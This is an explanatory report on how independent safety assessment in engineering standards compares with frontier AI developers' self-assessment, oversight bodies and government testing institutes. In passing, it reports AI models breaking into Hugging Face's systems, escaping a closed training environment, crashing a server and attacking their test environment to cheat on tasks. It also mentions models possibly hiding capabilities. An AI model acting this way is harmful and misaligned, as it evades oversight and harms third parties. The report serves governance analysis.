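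The review of the safety case also becomes stricter, from I1 at ASIL B to I3 at ASIL D, but the hazard analysis needs the strictest degree at every level. This guards against the kind of misclassification that can undermine the aviation rules. In a car project, a team that wrongly rates a dangerous function as ASIL A still has to convince a reviewer from outside its department. IEC 61508 protects less against this error, because a hazard analysis that understates the consequences also lowers the independence required of its own assessor.

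For example, a power steering system could turn the wheels sharply at motorway speed. The driver could do little about it and people could die, so the hazard is ASIL D. The head of the steering department decides when the system is ready for production. An engineer in that department who works on another team, with a different leader, meets I2. She does not meet I3, because the head of department controls her budget and promotion and also wants to release the product. An engineer in a central safety department with its own head and budget would meet I3, as long as the head of steering had no authority over that department.

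"Release authority" goes beyond the IEEE's three kinds of independence by separating the assessor from the person who decides to ship, who usually has the strongest reason to want a favourable result. Otherwise I3 closely resembles IEC 61508's independent organisation, as both require separation in management and resources but neither requires an outside firm.

The carmaker or its supplier also keeps the final decision. Someone in the company approves the release for production, based on the safety case and the assessment report, and the assessment does not lead to a state certificate. Private bodies such as Germany's TÜV companies certify compliance with ISO 26262, but their certificates have no official status. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. In Europe, the state approves new types of vehicle, and for some functions,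 such as automated driving, the authorities examine the manufacturer's safety evidence. This approval is a separate legal process. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), following that standard in industry does not create a legal presumption that a product complies with EU law either, because the EU has not harmonised it under any directive.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The third edition of IEC 61508 will extend the independence rules. The draft of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a new annex with three tables that set minimum degrees of independence, one for verification, one for validation, and one for audits and assessments. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it. Clause 8 of the 2010 edition sets minimum degrees only for assessments.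 The new edition will move closer to DO-178C, which has long had rules about who may verify what.

IEC's 2026 entry for the new edition lists the annex among the significant changes. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition and its two tables remain in force.

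The draft also addresses AI for the first time and sorts software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety methods, so the standard applies to it in full. Class II software needs extra measures, which are provided in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. No adequate set of methods exists yet for class III, and the draft does not extend its software requirements to this class, although SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs such software. A large neural network whose behaviour nobody can trace to its requirements would most likely belong in class III. Anton Alexeev of the consultancy Gofore suggested in November 2025 that the topic was still far from ready.

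In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a supplement on AI in cars. It is used alongside ISO 26262 and keeps that standard's degrees of independence, I0 to I3.

### Where a frontier model would fall

| | IEC 61508 (2010) | ISO 26262 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the degree of independence | The worst consequence in early and late phases, and the SIL in design | The ASIL, except that a review of the hazard analysis always needs I3 |
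| Lowest level | Independent person | No assessment required at ASIL A |
| Highest level | Independent organisation | I3 |
| Effect of novelty | Favours the stricter of two options | None on the degree |
| May the developer's own staff assess at the highest level? | Yes, from a separate organisation with its own management and resources | Yes, if independent in management, resources and release authority |
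| Possible recommendations | Acceptance, qualified acceptance, rejection | Acceptance, conditional acceptance, rejection |
| State certificate | No | No |

Both standards assume a system with defined functions, such as closing a valve or steering a car. A general-purpose model has no such list of functions, so a frontier developer could not comply with either standard simply by hiring the right assessor. SILs also measure how often a function fails when needed, which makes little sense when someone is trying to defeat it. A safeguard that refuses to help with biological weapons may fail every time once someone discovers and shares the right wording. The tables can therefore only suggest, by analogy, how much independence safety engineers would expect for a comparable danger.

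The consequence table is the more useful of the two because it does not require a SIL. Developers test frontier models for severe risks, including help with biological weapons, and a biological attack could kill very many people. That would place the assessment in the last row, which requires an independent organisation. The table considers the worst consequence and not its likelihood, so a chemical company cannot choose a less independent assessor by arguing that an explosion is improbable. Similarly, a developer could not do so by arguing that the danger is speculative. It would have to argue that the harm is not credible at all, which is hard to maintain while it tests for that harm.

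Someone who expects several deaths at worst would use the third row, where the four factors decide between a department and an organisation. Complexity and the novelty of the technology clearly favour an organisation. A developer could argue that it has experience with a similar design, because a new model is often built much like the previous one. This argument is weaker than it would be for a reactor, because the developer has no experience with the additional abilities that make the new model more dangerous.

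ISO 26262 leads to much the same result. Its severity scale stops at fatal injury and does not distinguish one death from thousands, so it offers little guidance on catastrophes. But a hazard that can kill, arises in everyday use and leaves people little chance to avoid the harm is rated ASIL D, which requires an assessment with I3 independence.

Clause 8 also requires the assessment to come before the hazard exists. A model may be dangerous before its public release, for instance if the developer's staff already use it or if someone could steal it. By analogy, the first full assessment would have to come before the developer started using the model internally.

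Even on this strict reading, the assessor could be a unit within the developer's company, provided it had its own management and a protected budget, and the executives who decide on releases had no authority over it. A safety team that reports to the head of model development would not qualify.

But an in-house assessor of car steering compares the evidence with hundreds of published requirements, which her employer may have helped to draft but cannot change alone. A frontier developer writes its own framework and can revise it, so an in-house assessor there would judge the company's evidence by the company's criteria. Separation in management, resources and release authority therefore protects less at a frontier developer than at a carmaker, which strengthens the case for an outside assessor beyond what either standard requires.

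## 2023 to 2026: frontier developers test their models and judge the results

Anthropic published the first frontier framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

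At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies committed to publishing such frameworks, and by late 2025, 12 companies had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares them without grading them. Most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, provide for tests to detect when a model is reaching one, and promise stronger security and safeguards for a model that does. Most also name conditions under which the company would halt development or release. Somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people who work for the developer make those decisions.

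### How Anthropic decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote this definition and revised it in April and July 2026, noting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

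Anthropic's own specialists assess the risk and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. They draw on the company's tests and, "as appropriate", on tests by outsiders. Colleagues then check the draft for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release, so they also settle any dispute over a borderline result. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on a comparison with the risk from other companies' models.

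The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, and publishes a list of changes with each. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead.

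Version 3 also requires Anthropic to arrange a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report both covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits so much from its public version that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. The second condition is met if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust considers the redactions significant. At least 200 employees see the full report and could object. The trust can also request a review.

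The trust approves the choice of reviewer for such a review. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income and reputation should not depend entirely on work with AI developers. It sees the report with almost no redactions and may publish its criticism as long as it leaves out confidential information.

The timing is less satisfactory, because reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does, when the chief executive and the officer have already approved it. They then have 30 days to comment. A model could be in use before they respond, whereas IEC 61508 calls for an assessment before the hazard exists. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board's review. It wants the public and its staff to take the reviewers' judgement seriously, but the policy sets no consequences for an unfavourable review.

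About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. In functional safety this is called an audit, because it does not cover whether the decisions were right. Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy found lapses that an audit could also find. A round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic disclosed the lapses, but nobody outside the company judged how much they mattered.

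### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, assesses the evidence. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members to one-year terms.

The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has a High threshold, for models that make existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create dangers of a new kind. A decision then goes through these steps:

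1. The advisory group approves the analysis of threats on which the thresholds rest.
2. OpenAI's staff develop or adopt automated tests and fix in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold.
3. Staff run the tests and report the results to the group.
4. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and may ask for deeper tests first. The scores inform this decision but do not settle it, because the group makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".
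5. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
6. The chief executive, or the person designated, decides on release and can do so without the group.

A board committee has authority to delay a release, as OpenAI (2025) noted in an update on its voluntary commitments. Changes to the framework follow the same process, in which the group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides.

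The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did these assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an outsider a vote on release. What they promise instead varies with the wording:

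| Document | What outsiders would do | Wording | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Review a Risk Report in full | "will complete" | The model is past the AI research threshold and the report is significantly redacted |
| Anthropic's policy | Review a Risk Report or part of it | "will conduct" | The trust requests it |
| Anthropic's policy | Comment on a draft | "will usually also seek" | Usually |
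| Anthropic's policy | Check that Anthropic followed its procedures | "will commission" | About once a year |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Test a model's capabilities | "when available and feasible" | OpenAI thinks the release warrants deeper testing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Try to defeat the safeguards | "if high quality third-party testing is available" | OpenAI thinks the release warrants it |
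| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Give an expert opinion on the evidence | "may opt to get" | The advisory group wants one |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Help to assess risks or safeguards | "may solicit and obtain" | OpenAI wants it |

Most of the promises that use the word "will" depend on a condition that the developer itself judges. The exceptions, both Anthropic's, are the yearly check of procedures and the reviews that the trust can request.

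The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, sets out a similar procedure. The company defines "critical capability levels" and runs early warning tests, with alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to that level and draw up a response, with help from outside experts as needed, and internal councils approve the response. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, and its own governance bodies decide whether the case is good enough. This is closer in form to engineering practice, but the same company still writes and judges the safety case.

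### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

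Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not specify whether this rule applies to a model that only might be Critical. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue under closer monitoring. It also said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

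OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further evidence from the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so its staff built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

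In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. In another test, the models had a chance to cheat on very hard or impossible tasks by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level.

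OpenAI's judgement about Astra's capability went against its commercial interest by delaying parts of the model's development and adding security work. The case suggests that developers do not always find their own models harmless.

The judgement about the safeguards is harder to check. In the refusal test, about one request in twelve got past the model's own training, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to catch such requests. OpenAI did not state in its announcement the lowest acceptable refusal rate or how much the other layers had to catch. Outsiders helped attack the safeguards, but OpenAI alone decided that the results were good enough. A different assessor might well have agreed, but the framework sets no figure for "sufficiently minimize", so anyone who disagreed would have had no written standard to cite.

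OpenAI was also revising its framework while applying it. In the 2025 version, the company had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the final decision, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

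In the breach that title refers to, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing.

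An outside assessor might also have underestimated the model. But the low estimate also removed a check that might have corrected it, just as a wrongly assigned level can in aircraft software.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, the threshold at which its policy then required a detailed case on the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than an earlier one. This was a sensible response to the doubt, because readers could examine the reasoning even though Anthropic had itself decided whether the model met the threshold.

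### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The lack of a written standard is a common problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They drew up 65 weighted criteria on how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored every framework on every criterion and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores.

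Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best commitment from any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to a lack of known methods. The gap between this company and the median was widest in governance, where it would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be invented.

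The study found that independent oversight, including internal audit, was largely absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. It also found that most companies qualify important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and leave unclear who has the final say. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The study concluded that the frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

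These scores warrant some caution. The study was done at SaferAI, which had already rated companies' frameworks, and its criteria follow a risk management model whose lead author also co-wrote the study. Another group could have weighted the criteria differently. The scores measure written commitments, so a company that tests carefully but writes vaguely would score badly. They also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. But anyone can check the findings on discretionary wording against the companies' documents, and OpenAI's rules on outside testing closely match those findings.

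### Why developers keep the decision

Speed is one of several reasons developers give for assessing their own models. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it could now build and release better models more often, and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. Astra went from the first public warning to release in 27 days, less than the 30 days that Anthropic allows an outside reviewer for comments. A review on those terms that began on 1 September would have delayed the release by four weeks. That delay matters to a company with close competitors, but it is short for a product that OpenAI placed in its most dangerous category.

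The developers also argue that the science of testing models is immature. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it stopped prescribing particular tests and asked its staff for an overall argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. Its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical, and nobody could say with confidence how large a safety margin to leave. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

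Immature science is a good reason not to fix a list of tests years ahead, but a poor reason for letting developers judge their own results. When a result needs a holistic judgement, the conclusion depends more on who makes it and what they stand to lose than it does when the test has an agreed pass mark. IEC 61508 likewise treats novelty and complexity as reasons to use a more independent assessor.

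Competition is another reason, although it mainly explains why developers hesitate to make binding commitments. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. This could justify weaker promises about safeguards, but a company can let outsiders judge whether its risk assessment is sound without committing to pause.

Finally, developers point to a shortage of suitable reviewers, an argument related to the claim that outsiders lack the necessary expertise. Anthropic calls outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. But Anthropic also says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

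## 2023 to 2026: safety oversight separated from product teams inside the developer

A developer that cannot find suitable outside reviewers can still separate the people who judge a model from the people who build it. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 accept an assessor from the same company even at their strictest levels, if that assessor is truly separate from the team that builds the product. Banks have long used a similar separation, and Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has proposed that AI developers copy them.

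### Three lines of defence

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) divides risk management among three groups. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the models and manage the risks that arise. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The first two lines answer to management. The third line is internal audit, a permanent team that checks the work of the other two and reports directly to the board of directors.

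Boards need such a team because many directors work part-time and rely mainly on executives for information. A chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises it on how far to trust that report.

A developer's staff might test whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and report that it could not. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists several ways such a result could mislead. The staff may have left out an important test, or the laboratory result may not carry over to real use. Researchers who want to release the model may explain away a worrying score, and the model may hide what it can do. Internal auditors could examine how the staff chose the tests, attend the meeting where they interpret the scores, and check that the company is following its own framework. They would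 report any serious flaw to the board, which can replace the chief executive.

Internal audit is more than a functional safety audit under IEC 61508, but it differs from the assessor's job. Internal auditors tell the board whether the company has a sound way of judging risk, and do not normally decide whether a particular model is safe enough. A developer that wanted an in-house equivalent of the IEC 61508 assessor would also have to give someone that task.

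Internal auditors have some advantages over outsiders. Schuett points out that outside auditors may lack context and usually see a company at a single moment, and that companies may not want to show them unfinished research. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) looks at how to staff an internal team so that it protects confidential information and stays independent, and how often the team can check the company's work without slowing it too much.

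There is little evidence that the three lines model works, though it is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the finding is about perceptions.

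Critics of the model have described how it fails in banks. Second-line staff work close to the people who make the profits and may come to share their attitude to risk. They often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Internal auditors sometimes side with the managers they are supposed to check. When there are several layers of checking, everyone may assume that someone else will catch a mistake.

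Schuett, a leading advocate of internal audit, accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and recommends outside auditors as a complement to internal audit. He also expects regulation to become necessary eventually, because developers should not be able to "grade their own homework".

As of 2024, Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function for these risks. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has internal auditors, but he observed that internal auditors at large technology companies often neglect the risks AI poses to society.

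### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does much of what Schuett expects of a second line. But its members are OpenAI employees appointed by the chief executive or a designee, and the chief executive can reject its advice. The group is not publicly known to have ever recommended against a release.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit controls the corporation, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before allowing it. When directors make safety decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.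 The committee can also require safeguards and halt a model's release.

The committee has used this authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He said he had met no resistance. This is the best public evidence that an internal body has delayed a frontier model, although OpenAI has not explained which models the committee delayed, or why.

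The committee's independence is weaker than its legal powers suggest. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not sit on the company's board. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October, to name a second such member. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth nearly $200 billion and relies on the company for resources and staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on the nonprofit's oversight of the company.

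Part-time directors without staff can act only on what others tell them. On 27 June, before the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time. An internal audit team that reported to the committee could have told it that the people running these tests were also deciding whether the tests were safe to continue.

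### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI has since changed when it reviews a model. In September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. By November, it had divided a model's life into three stages (research, use by staff, and release), with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

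According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the new system, each review covers the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions and replays records of earlier programming work to see how it behaves. This review matters because, once staff are using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and re-examines any warnings from internal use. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

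A review now comes before staff expose the company's own systems to the model, which is close to the timing IEC 61508 requires. The reviewers' independence has changed less. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage and that the board committee oversees them. Neither arrangement guarantees that someone outside the responsible team will judge every safety case. OpenAI has separately arranged for outside organisations to assess parts of its work, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

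On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from a training environment that should have been closed. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The pause delayed OpenAI's own work, and it is evidence against the view that a developer will always put speed first. But the decision was easier than most decisions about release, because the model had visibly bypassed a restriction.

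### Anthropic's officer, reviewers and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision on releases with the chief executive, which makes the officer unsuitable as an independent assessor. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A senior scientist can understand the evidence very well, but under ISO 26262 a person who helps decide on a release, and whose company gains from it, could not also serve as the independent assessor. The officer is not publicly known to have refused a release.

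The colleagues who review drafts of Anthropic's Risk Reports are further from that decision. Schuett also mentions a team that Anthropic set up to look for ways its methods of controlling models could fail. Such a team has a reason to look for flaws, because finding them is how its members succeed. But Anthropic employs them, and they can only advise.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside Anthropic's management and can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. They have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

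Only some Risk Reports need the trust's approval. If the trust disputed any other report, it could request an outside review or use its power over the board, but replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to stop a release that may be only a week away. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped a release.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind described two internal councils in 2025. Its chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility led the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett had earlier said dealt mostly with the company's ethical principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a second council for extreme risks from highly capable AI.

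The company chooses and pays the people on these councils. Its framework allows its governance bodies to reject a safety case, but no rejection has become public.

### How the bodies compare with an independent department

| Body | Who chooses its members | Financial tie to the developer | Can it stop a release? | Publicly known to have delayed or stopped one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | Employees | No | No |
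| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit owns a large stake and relies on the company for resources | Yes | Yes, two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Employee | Yes, together with the chief executive | No |
| Anthropic's internal reviewers | Anthropic | Employees | No | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | No financial stake | Directly only in some cases | No |
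| Google DeepMind's councils | Google DeepMind | Employees | Yes, on paper | No |

Under ISO 26262, an assessor's independence depends on separation from the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. OpenAI's advisory group, Anthropic's officer and reviewers, and Google DeepMind's councils are not separate in management, because they work under the same chief executive as the people who build the models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate in management. OpenAI's board committee is also outside the management hierarchy, but most of its members are directors of the company.

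None of the six oversight bodies has a publicly documented budget that the developer could not cut. The clearest weakness is that the committee depends on the company for staff, because members who lack the time to examine the evidence can make little use of a veto.

Anthropic's officer clearly fails the test of release authority, as does any council led by executives responsible for releasing products. OpenAI's advisory group does not make the final decision, but its members are appointed by the person who does. The board committee does better because it can block a release proposed by someone else. That power goes beyond the standards, which do not give an assessor the power to stop a product.

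The bodies that know the evidence best therefore have little independence, and the more independent bodies have few people to examine it. A developer could address both problems by creating a full-time assessment unit with its own budget and a head whom only the board committee could appoint or dismiss. Such a unit could meet the requirements for an independent department without outside assessors, but none of the three companies has announced one.

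### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Employees can also act as a check by objecting to a decision. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how safely they can do so. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. A spokesperson said an investigation had found that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

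The researchers answered on 8 October with an open letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied wrongdoing and wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

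The next day, OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust". It said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

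OpenAI has not published the material that it says they mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had good grounds to dismiss them. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks details of an unreleased model, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. The case therefore does not establish that OpenAI punished dissent. The letter also does not prove that other employees have fallen silent, since the people who wrote it had already left and had a stake in the dispute.

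It is undisputed that OpenAI's management investigated the researchers, judged them and dismissed them. Part of the disagreement concerned contact with an outside investigator, and employees may not know in advance how much candour their employer will accept in such contact. When aircraft makers' employees make findings for the FAA, they have a public role that the law protects from their supervisors. OpenAI's researchers had no such role, so even a fully justified dismissal could make their colleagues more cautious with the next investigator.

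### Protection for employees who report a danger

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

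That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to METR instead of the attorney general cannot rely on this part of the Act, even if METR is better able to understand the concern. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblowing rules to reports of AI Act breaches.

Company policies give staff further ways to raise safety concerns. Any OpenAI employee may propose that the company disclose a safety incident. If people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides, according to 日本時事新聞. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, staff could report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board.

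Schuett proposes internal audit as a safer place to take such a concern. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An internal auditor could take the matter directly to the board, and the engineer would not have to send confidential information outside the company.

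## 2023 to 2025: governments set up institutes to test frontier models

In 2023, the British and American governments began to build testing teams that no developer employed or paid. TIME reported that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited the heads of leading AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park that November and persuaded each of them to let officials test new models before release. On 2 November, at the end of the summit, the UK government turned its existing taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce announced an American institute the same week in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

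### What the two institutes were for

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from Britain's science ministry, DSIT, gives the country's reasons for setting up its institute. Most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. The companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality. Tests for risks to national security also required secret knowledge that only governments had.

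DSIT asked the institute to test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The tests were to cover whether a system could help people with weapons or cyberattacks, whether it could harm society, for example by giving biased advice, how strong its safeguards were, and whether people could lose control of it.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that week, and the institute was to help the Department of Commerce carry it out. The institute was also to evaluate advanced models and develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content.

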